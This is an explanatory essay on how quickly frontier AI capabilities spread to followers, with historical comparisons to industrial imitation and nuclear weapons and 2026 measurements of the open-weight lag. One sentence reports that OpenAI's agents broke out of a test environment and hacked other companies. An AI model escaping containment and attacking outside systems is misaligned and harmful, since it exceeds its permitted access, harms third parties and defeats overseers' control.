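# How fast frontier AI capabilities spread to followers, and what that means for restraint

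## What diffusion and restraint mean here

When one company trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model that can do what no earlier model could, others usually reach the same level some months later, partly through their own research and partly by learning from the first company's work. Diffusion here means the progress that followers make by learning from the leader's work. Its speed matters to proposals for slowing AI development for safety, because a company or country that slows down alone leaves its rivals free to continue.

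A country that halts work on stronger AI models, to make its existing ones safer and guard them against theft, can stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. A follower that learns from the leader slows down when the leader stops producing anything new to learn from. If the follower kept its speed, a country that was six months ahead and halted for a year would lose its lead after six months and end the year six months behind. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the summer of 2026, estimates that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

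### How developers make a model, and what a follower can learn from it

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called model weights, and training adjusts them to improve the model's outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Researchers first look for better methods and test them on a small scale, while other teams collect and clean the text, images and code from which the model will learn. Pre-training, the first phase of the training run, then takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Post-training, the second phase, refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers; it needs less computing power but a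 great deal of human labour. The company usually deploys the finished model internally first, where staff test it and may use it for their own programming and research. The developer can then release it as a closed-weight model, which customers use through a website or programming interface while the weights stay private, or as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

How a follower can obtain a leader's capabilities depends on the stage of development. Research spreads through published papers, employees who change companies, and espionage. A training run reveals little to outsiders while it is under way, but it produces a file of weights that a thief could copy and use without repeating the work. Internal use reveals almost nothing. Release reveals far more, even when the weights stay private, because a rival can query the model in bulk and train its own model on the answers,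 a method called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, it can bring a follower close to the frontier but cannot directly advance the frontier itself.

The interval between training and release complicates every measurement of a lead. If a leader held each model for seven months and its follower released at once, a six-month lag between public releases would mean a thirteen-month lag between the laboratories. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. Sources disagree about how long the interval is now. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*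 describes months of internal use before release as normal for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whereas Redwood Research thinks competition has pushed companies to release fairly soon after training and testing.

### Raw lead and catch-up time

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that anyone has reached at a given time. The released frontier counts only models that outsiders can use. The leader is the developer or country at the frontier, and a follower is a developer or country that is behind the frontier and trying to reach it. The raw lead, or calendar lag, is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing today.

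Observers can calculate a raw lead from the dates of comparable models, at least for publicly known models. Nobody can observe catch-up time until a leader stops, so the existing figures for it come from judgement or mathematical models.

Months are also a poor measure of a lead when progress is speeding up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models AI progressing over 18 months from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A six-month lead would therefore cover more than half of the progress at the end of the period, but only a small fraction near the beginning.

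An example with two runners shows why raw lead and catch-up time can differ. The first runner covers 10 kilometres a month. The second is 60 kilometres behind and also covers 10 kilometres a month, so the raw lead is six months. The second runner covers only 2 of her 10 kilometres through her own effort. The other 8 come from an elastic rope that ties her to the first runner and pulls harder the more it stretches.

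Now the first runner stops. The second is initially still moving at 10 kilometres a month, but she slows as the gap closes because the rope pulls less. After three months she is about 35 kilometres behind and her speed has fallen below 7. After six months, when she would have caught up at her original speed, she is still almost 19 kilometres behind and moving at about 4.5 a month. She catches up after twelve months. The rope stands for diffusion. As a follower closes in on a stationary leader, it runs out of things to copy and must rely on its own research.

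Gan puts the same reasoning into a formula. If a follower's own research carries it forward by *a* each month, and diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the gap *G* each month, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*.

For the runners, *a* is 2, *G* is 60 and *δ* is 8/60, which gives 12.1 months. The result depends heavily on how much of the follower's speed comes from the rope. A follower who ran 10 kilometres a month without the rope would need six months, the same as the raw lead. If the rope supplied half her speed, she would need a little over eight months, and if it supplied nine-tenths, more than fifteen. If it supplied all her speed, she would keep getting closer but never catch up.

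Gan took the raw lead and the one-year catch-up time from AI Futures Project, which chose the year by its own judgement, and calculated how much diffusion would reconcile them. The result is therefore not evidence that real followers get four-fifths of their speed from the leader. Diffusion would have to supply 94 percent of the follower's progress if the raw lead were four months, and 58 percent if it were eight. Anyone who thinks Chinese developers depend on American work for less than four-fifths of their speed should also expect them to catch up sooner.

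### Whose lead over whom

Arguments about "the lead" in AI often conflate the gaps between American companies, between American and Chinese developers, and between closed and open-weight models.

The leading American companies are very close to one another in capability. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were within about two points of each other on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap between the best closed and the best open-weight models was eight points. A single company that stopped for a year would probably lose its place to a domestic competitor well before a Chinese one caught up. Commercial pressure makes such a stop even less likely. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's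 dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars.

So the year of catch-up time that AI Futures Project estimates applies to the United States as a whole rather than to any one company, assuming the government holds back all American developers together. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, distinguishes an American research lead of a few months from an advantage of about nine to one in computing power for AI, and regards the computing power as the real advantage. A year's halt could use up the research lead but leave the chips in place.

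Open-weight models have lagged closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026, by Epoch AI's count. This lag measures how soon anyone can download and run a model of a given level of capability. It is different from China's lag, although many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Alibaba, a Chinese company, offered its Qwen 3.6 Plus only through a programming interface, while OpenAI and Google have each published the weights of some of their models. A Chinese developer's best model may be closed and nearer the frontier than any model it lets the public download.

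### Ways of holding back

A leader can finish a model and not release it. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it cancelled a release over safety concerns, in one of the cases Parrack cites. Rivals then have no outputs to distil, but the company can still use the model in its own research, so the frontier may keep advancing while the released frontier does not. A leader that withholds a release may therefore lose revenue but does not necessarily lose any of its lead.

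A developer can also release the model but limit who may use it, and for what. This option depends on keeping the weights private. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, control access and withdraw the model, but that once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies that nobody can recall. A rival that gets access to a restricted model, openly or under a false name, can still distil it.

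Slowing research takes effect earlier, while models are being developed. Since the summer of 2026 this has usually been called pacing, which Parrack defines as running frontier research deliberately below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. AI Futures Project suggests several rules a government could use to do this. One would make companies spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research with published results, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Another would forbid them to use any model in AI research until nine months after its training. The public would then probably get to use a new model before the company's own researchers could use it to develop the next one, which reverses the usual order.

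A leader that slows down keeps more of its position than one that stops. The first runner could drop from 10 kilometres a month to 2, the speed her rival can manage unaided, and never lose the lead, though the gap between them would shrink towards zero.

Stopping means training no stronger models, for a time or for good. AI Futures Project proposes a stopgap version in which companies would devote all their computing power to outside customers. Some progress would still continue, since engineers could find cheaper ways to run existing models and a company might stockpile training data beforehand. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports slowing but opposes stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for enough time to make each model safe and for outside evaluators to confirm it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a stop or a pause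 infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

Slowing or stopping development also affects the follower, which would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. AI Futures Project counts this among the reasons for the United States to act even if China does not. Withholding a model from release hinders only distillation, since the follower can still steal the research secrets.

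Restraint is unilateral when a leader holds back without a matching promise from its rivals. The same measure can be unilateral towards some rivals and not others. For example, a federal rule that bound every American developer would make restraint mutual among those companies, but it would still be unilateral towards China.

These choices became a policy dispute in the summer of 2026, after a series of disclosures described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code. In July, OpenAI reported that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment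 and hacked at least two other companies. Within days, more than a thousand employees of leading developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which requested tools to slow the whole field. American companies and officials feared that slowing down alone would give China the lead. At the same time, in a separate dispute over copying, Anthropic demanded a crackdown on large-scale distillation but denied that it had ever sought a ban on open-weight models (Willison, 2026).

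By September, Amodei was arguing that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, though he thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most about one year by acting alone, and several years, perhaps decades, through an international agreement.

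## How long rivals took to copy earlier technologies

The value of a year's lead depends on how quickly rivals usually copy a technology. Economists have measured how long imitation takes in industry for decades, and historians can trace the Soviet pursuit of the atomic bomb almost month by month. Their estimates range from about a year to more than a century, largely because they measure the time to different events. A company may hear of a rival's product years before it can sell its own version, and a country may use a technology for generations without learning to make it.

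### Companies copying companies

The economist Edwin Mansfield's 1985 paper *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* used data from 100 American firms. It found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and that details of how the product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year. Many products take longer than 18 months to develop, so a rival could be working on a competing product before the original reached the market.

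Some of this information leaks to rivals in conversation. Von Hippel (1988) observes in *The Sources of Innovation* that specialised know-how is often unpublished. An engineer who lacks it must either work it out from scratch, which is slow and expensive, or ask someone who has it, and the people most likely to have it often work for a competitor.

Building on a rival's work takes longer than hearing about it. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) used citations to measure how soon one firm's work appeared in another's. The most common lag averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. These lags include the time the second firm spent doing and publishing its own research, which is partly why they are so much longer than Mansfield's.

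An earlier study by Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner (1981) measured the cost and time needed to bring a copy of a new product to market. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected figures on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of copying the other 14. The cost covered everything from applied research to factory equipment and the start of marketing, and the time ran from the imitator's first applied research to its first sale. On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as innovation and took about 70 percent as long.

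Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator took either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator. In about one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had years of experience with related products and knew things that no patent disclosed. Patents gave only modest protection. Rivals copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years, and firms estimated that a patent raised the imitator's cost by a median of 11 percent. The figure was about 30 percent for prescription drugs, because without a patent a competitor could often work out a drug's composition and start making it quickly and cheaply. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have helped the imitator by forcing the innovator to reveal what it was keeping secret.

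How long the innovator stays ahead also depends on when the imitator starts. Suppose a company needs five years to develop a product and an imitator needs three and a half. If the imitator waits for the product to go on sale, the innovator has the market to itself for three and a half years. If the imitator hears of the project 15 months in and starts then, it finishes three months before the innovator, assuming it still needs only three and a half years. In practice it would probably need longer, because it could not take apart a product that did not yet exist. AI developers are closer to the early starter, since each is usually working on its next model before its rivals release theirs.

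Mansfield's average also offers a rough comparison for Gan's calculation, in which diffusion supplies four-fifths of a follower's speed. If two firms are equally able but only one can learn from the other, and the learner needs 70 percent of the time the other took, then diffusion supplies about three-tenths of the learner's speed. In Gan's formula, a follower that dependent on diffusion, with a raw lag of six months, would catch a stationary leader in about seven months rather than twelve. Diffusion would supply a larger share of a weaker firm's speed, because that firm would have needed longer than the innovator to do the work alone.

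Competitors also arrive much sooner than they once did. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured the time between the first commercial sale and the arrival of later competitors for 46 major new products in the United States. It averaged almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which eroded the first firm's cost advantage, though growing markets also helped. With 46 products spread over a century, a few slow cases could substantially raise the early average, but it would take many of them to produce a tenfold fall. A company also counts as having entered the market even if its version is markedly worse.

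### Technologies crossing borders

The lags between countries are far longer. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn seldom had a date of first use, so they inferred one from the shape of each country's growth curve. Use of a new technology climbs steeply at first and then flattens. If one country's curve is still steep when another's has flattened, the first country probably started later. They estimated the common features of the curve from American data, which they trusted most, and then found the starting date that best fitted each other country. The method is unreliable where records are poor. In their 2008 version, which gave an average lag of 47 years, they discarded nearly a third of the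 estimates because these dated a country's adoption of a technology to more than ten years before its invention.

Countries adopted merchant steamships and motorships at very different times. The technology is dated from an American steamboat patent of 1788, and the estimated adoption dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. But Japan generally adopted technologies invented in the twentieth century faster than the average rich country, and it adopted one major steelmaking process five years sooner than other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

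Later inventions spread faster. For every decade later that a technology was invented, the adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter on average. The trend was almost as strong before 1950 as after it, so computers did not start it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the analysis to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 117 years for the mechanised spindles of the eighteenth century, six for the internet and two for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks.

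Solar power and electric cars look like exceptions, at 56 and 37 years. Both need more physical equipment than a website does, but the choice of starting date also matters. Fink and colleagues count from a 1954 laboratory cell for solar power and a 1973 General Motors prototype for electric cars, long before most buyers would have wanted either. But they count 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009. AI would also seem to have spread slowly if it were timed from the first neural networks of the 1950s.

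These lags measure how long countries took to start using a technology. A country that imports its locomotives has adopted the railway, and in the same sense a country adopts AI when its people open accounts with an American company. Fink and colleagues also found that developing economies used the technologies they had adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies did. Such figures are useful for judging who benefits from an invention, but they are of little help in estimating how soon a rival could build its own.

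### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

Nuclear weapons are a better guide to that, since several governments badly wanted to build them and the leader tried to stop most of them. A fission bomb splits heavy atoms. A two-stage thermonuclear bomb, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to compress and ignite fusion fuel and can be hundreds of times more powerful. The table shows each country's first test of each type, the delay after the first American test of that type, and the time between the country's own two tests.

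| Country | First fission test | Years after US | First two-stage test | Years after US | Years from fission to two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | – | 1 November 1952 | – | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 4.1 | 22 November 1955 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 October 1952 | 7.2 | 8 November 1957 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 14.6 | 24 August 1968 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
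| China | 16 October 1964 | 19.3 | 17 June 1967 | 14.6 | 2.7 |
| India | 18 May 1974 | 28.8 | none confirmed | – | – |
| Pakistan | 28 May 1998 | 52.9 | none | – | – |
| North Korea | 9 October 2006 | 61.2 | none confirmed | – | – |

Some of the thermonuclear dates are debatable. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb containing fusion fuel in August 1953, but it had only one stage. Britain tested a two-stage design in May 1957, but the yield was much lower than intended. China tested the two-stage principle at reduced yield in December 1966. India announced a thermonuclear test in 1998, though many outside experts think it partly failed. North Korea announced one in 2017, and outsiders can't confirm the design.

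The long delays in the lower rows mostly reflect when a government decided it wanted a bomb. Pakistan tested 53 years after the United States, but its weapons programme began only in the 1970s. Even among countries that were trying, those that started with more knowledge did not always test first. British scientists had worked inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, yet Britain tested three years after the Soviet Union. It had decided to build its own bomb only in January 1947, after Congress cut off cooperation, and it spent much less on the work than the Soviet Union did. China tested a fission bomb more than four years after France but tested a hydrogen bomb 14 months before France did.

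### What espionage saved the Soviet Union

Soviet physicists were studying the atomic bomb before the United States had built one. By 1941 two of them, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, had calculated that a bomb might need only about ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium. A British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow that October through a spy, but the German army was approaching the city, and the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, suspected a trick. The physicist Igor Kurchatov then ran a small research project for the rest of the war. Stalin turned it into a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

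The most valuable intelligence came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos. The historian David Holloway describes it in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Fuchs reported that plutonium atoms tend to split spontaneously, a serious problem for bomb designers that Soviet scientists could not have discovered because they had no plutonium to test. He also described in detail the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy that design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

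Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of his book of the same name. That would mean espionage saved between 16 months and a little over three years. Other estimates are slightly lower. In November 1950, Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put the saving from Fuchs at one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. The true saving can't be known for certain, but one to two years fits all three estimates.

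Much of the Soviet delay came from materials, which limited how much time the plans of a working bomb could save. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the programme, about half of them mining or prospecting for ore. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, but problems at the first plutonium reactor closed it for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. At the end of the war, Soviet scientists found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor, about as much time as the lower estimates say Fuchs saved the whole programme.

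Secrecy also reduced the value of the stolen information. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research, which they credited to his intuition, and let them repeat the work.

The Soviet programme took almost exactly four years from Stalin's decree to the first test. The American one took three years and nine months from October 1941, when President Roosevelt told his advisers to go ahead. By Mansfield's measure, the imitation took slightly longer than the original despite the stolen plans, but the Soviet Union had just lost some 26 million people and much of its industry. Holloway's dates imply that it would have taken about five and a half to seven and a half years without espionage. The spies therefore cut the time by between a quarter and nearly a half, again well short of four-fifths. That figure leaves out what the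 Soviet Union learned openly. The bombing of Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work, and that same month the American government published an official account of how it had organised the project.

Like a leading AI developer today, American forecasters had to guess how long a rival would need without knowing what had leaked. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that in 1946, physicists who weighed Soviet talent, industry and access to uranium estimated five years, or about 1951. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that year that the Soviets might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had helped run the wartime project, said in 1948 that it would take until at least 1952 and that 1970 would not surprise him. Except for Compton's later date, these forecasts agree well with Holloway's estimate for a Soviet Union without spies. The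 forecasters seem to have judged Soviet science and industry about right but missed the leak. The CIA office responsible for such estimates was abolished in 1950, and its critics' main complaint was that it had failed to predict the Soviet test, according to Steury's *Dissecting Soviet Analysis, 1946-50*.

Espionage helped the Soviets much less with the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas, but they did not amount to a workable design. The Americans themselves debated in 1949 and 1950 whether to build the weapon at all, and did not find a workable design until 1951. Soviet physicists worked out their own two-stage design in 1954 and tested it in November 1955, three years after the Americans. That delay was a year shorter than for the fission bomb, which they had copied from stolen plans. By then they had the reactors, the laboratories and a large staff who had already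 built one kind of nuclear weapon. A follower with that much capacity may be able to stay close without the leader's secrets.

### Two explanations of military copying

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. The expense is easier to afford when the underlying technology also has civilian customers. Reorganisation is hardest for old institutions that define their task narrowly and seldom experiment.

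Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive, but an air force could drop them from the kind of bombers it already flew, so a rich government that wanted them could put them to use fairly easily. Aircraft carriers are expensive too, but they also require pilots, deck crews and escort ships to learn a new way of fighting together, which few navies have managed. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet it also spread unevenly. Many young militant groups adopted it after Hezbollah's attacks in Lebanon in the 1980s, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long-established methods and supporters to keep, did not. Horowitz concludes that an innovation that mainly takes money gives its inventor a short advantage over other rich states, while one that requires deep reorganisation can give a much longer advantage to whoever manages it first.

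Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the difficulty starts earlier, with making the weapon at all. They accept that borrowing the leader's research largely made things easy for latecomers before the First World War. But contrary to the common view, they argue that weapons have since become so complex that this advantage has mostly gone.

An early case is the naval race between Britain and Germany. HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, entered service in December 1906. Germany's first equivalent, the Nassau, followed less than three years later, in October 1909, and German battleships soon matched British ones. Germany already had excellent steelmakers, shipyards and engine builders, and much of their civilian expertise carried over to warships.

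Their modern case is China's attempt to match the F-22, an American fighter whose shape and coating make it hard to detect by radar. China had access to foreign components and had obtained a great deal of data on American aircraft through hacking, but it still struggled, especially with engines. A modern fighter has so many interdependent parts that a small change to improve one can spoil the performance of several others. Engineers learn to deal with this through years of testing and failure. Much of what they learn exists only as the shared experience of large teams, so it can't be acquired by copying the drawings. Experience with simpler products also helps less than it did for the German shipyards.

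The comparison explains persuasively why stolen plans are not enough. It is weaker evidence that copying has slowed, because modern fighters take a long time to develop even without copying. The US Air Force began looking for the aircraft that became the F-22 in 1981 and put it into service in December 2005. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, just under 12 years later. That delay was four times as long as Germany's with battleships, but only half the time the Americans had taken to get the F-22 into service. The Gillis would reply that the J-20 was still not as good as the F-22, but that is a point about performance, not timing. Two cases also cannot separate the effect of complexity from the effects of everything else that changed over a century.

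The two explanations are compatible. A government may be able to pay for a weapon and willing to reorganise around it, as Horowitz requires, and still be unable to build one that works as well as its rival's.

### What counts as having copied

The J-20's lag behind the F-22 depends on which milestones are compared. The J-20 first flew in January 2011, 20 years after the F-22's prototype and 13 years after the first production-standard F-22. It entered service 12 years after the F-22, and it had not yet matched the F-22's performance when the Gillis wrote.

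The Soviet bomb gives an even wider range of lags, depending on the milestone. The table's four-year lag ends at the first test. Carnegie Quarterly notes that the Soviet Union did not yet have a significant nuclear force then, while the United States already had 56 bombs in 1948. The Soviet stockpile did not overtake the American one until the late 1970s, three decades after the test. A list of first tests also leaves out South Africa, which built six bombs and dismantled them without ever confirming a test, and Israel, which most experts believe has had nuclear weapons since the 1960s.

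For AI, matching a rival's benchmark score is something like a first test. It shows that a follower has built a model with a certain ability, but not that the follower can serve the model to millions of customers or that the model performs as well on work the benchmark leaves out. Lags measured by benchmark scores therefore tend to be shorter than lags in practical use.

Well-known examples also give a biased picture of copying, because people mostly write about the copies that succeeded. Germany's wartime bomb project employed perhaps 1,000 people and never came close to producing a weapon. Sweden, Yugoslavia and Libya all worked towards nuclear weapons and gave up. If these attempts counted, the typical time to copy the bomb would be much longer, or would have no upper limit. The Mansfield study of 48 products suffers less from this bias because it sampled innovations whether or not anyone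 had copied them. About 40 percent of the successful patented products in that study still had no imitator after four years.

### Which precedents AI resembles

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. None of the military technologies could be copied this way. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a description of a bomb, but the Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium.

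A model on sale is like the prescription drugs in Mansfield's study, because a competitor can learn much of what it needs from the product itself. A rival that distils a model may reproduce much of what it can do without learning how its developer trained it. Commercial demand also helps followers. Horowitz's reasoning implies that a technology civilian customers pay for should spread more easily than one that only a defence ministry will buy, and frontier AI companies are selling to hundreds of millions of people.

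Training the next model, by contrast, requires large data centres, a great deal of electricity and advanced chips. A government can try to keep those chips from its rivals, much as the United States tried to corner the world's uranium after 1945. That attempt failed because uranium turned out to be fairly common. Advanced chips are harder to obtain because making them is one of the most complex industrial processes in the world, so the Gillis' argument fits chips better than it fits AI models. Training also requires combining data, software, hardware and several stages of refinement, and a developer learns from many failed experiments that it never publishes. Stolen weights would give a follower one model and only some of this knowledge.

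A follower could copy an existing model faster than rivals copied any earlier weapon, but it might still need years before it could produce a better one. Which matters more depends on the follower. A country with few chips and no experienced developers is in roughly the position of the Soviet Union in 1945, with most of the industrial work ahead of it. The leading Chinese companies already train their own large models and are only months behind. They are closer to the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, when it could design a hydrogen bomb without the American plans.

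## How far behind the frontier followers are now

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed models released by American companies. Chinese companies make nearly all the leading open-weight models, so these figures also give a rough idea of China's lag. Some of the variation reflects real differences between skills, but much of it comes from which tests are used and how the lag is counted. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, was about two months behind on tests chosen by its developer and about eight months behind on an American government agency's tests.

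### Putting models on one scale

Analysts measure a lag by putting models on a common scale, finding when a leader first reached the follower's score, and counting the months from then until the follower's release. Building the scale is difficult because few models take exactly the same tests, and a test that was hard in 2023 may be too easy to separate the models of 2026.

Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gets round this by giving each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's score on the benchmark should then be about

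score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope controls how quickly scores change around that point. If the slope is 0.2, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 88 percent and a model ten points below it 12 percent. If the slope is 0.4, they should score 98 and 2 percent. A steep benchmark is good for separating models of similar ability but useless for comparing two models far above its difficulty.

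A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. Two models with no test in common can still be placed on the same scale if other models share tests with both. The formula depends only on differences between ability and difficulty, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 at 130 points and GPT-5 from August 2025 at 150.

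The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, uses a simpler formula without a slope and applies it to individual tasks. On its scale, a model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

### A worked example

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with an ECI score of 151.6, on 20 April 2026. The first closed model in Epoch AI's table to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind when it was released. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had come close in October 2025, with a score of 150.2.

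That figure is uncertain because the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the lower end, the first closed model to match it is GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and the lag grows to almost eight and a half months. At the upper end, there is no lag, because no closed model had scored that high by 20 April. GPT-5.5 Pro was the first to do so, three days later.

Varying one model's score while holding the others fixed overstates the uncertainty in comparing them, because models' scores share many of the same errors. If a benchmark inflates every recent model's score, correcting it would lower both Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI accounts for this by drawing random samples of the benchmark scores, refitting the index to each sample, and comparing the two models within that sample. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed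 model in at least 5 percent of the samples.

This rule is generous to the follower. Noisier data also shorten the measured lag, because a model with an uncertain score is more likely to win 5 percent of the time. Under this rule, Epoch AI's average lag for January to May 2026 was four months. When it instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average rose to six months. Six months is probably the better estimate of how old the matching closed model is, while four months is closer to the shortest lag the data allow.

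Epoch AI also recalculates the lag for every day, so the lag grows until a better open-weight model appears. When the analysis ended on 28 May, Kimi K2.6 still had the highest score of any open-weight model in the table, and Gemini 3 Pro was more than six months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro might have changed the result, but it had no ECI score yet.

Estimates of past lags can change. In the table that Epoch AI published in October 2025, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 scored 134.8, which put it ten months behind OpenAI's o1-mini. By May 2026 its score had risen to 140.6, which put it seven months behind OpenAI's o1. The model was the same, but Epoch AI had added results for newer models and begun to pool a model's scores on different settings.

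### Why the same model gets different lags

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, puts the lag at 2.2 months.

CAISI's results show where the difference comes from. On well-known public tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the leaders. It scored 90 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 91 for Opus 4.6 and 96 for GPT-5.5, and it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. It did much worse on tests whose questions are not public. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46 percent, against 63 for Opus 4.6 and 79 for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites software tools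 in another programming language, it scored 44 percent, against 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5.

Across all the tests, V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6 should therefore have about a 76 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, and GPT-5.5 about a 93 percent chance.

As an American agency, CAISI might prefer to find a large American lead, just as DeepSeek would prefer to find a small one. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results. It also ran the model on chips it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions, so poor set-up is unlikely to explain the gap.

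Tuning to public tests is a better explanation. A developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, and the questions may end up in the training text. Epoch AI thinks that open-weight developers do more of this than closed ones, which would make its estimates of the lag too low. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open-weight models were about four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

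The lag may be even longer in everyday work. Developers train heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and these tasks also make convenient benchmarks, public or private. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

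### Different skills, different lags

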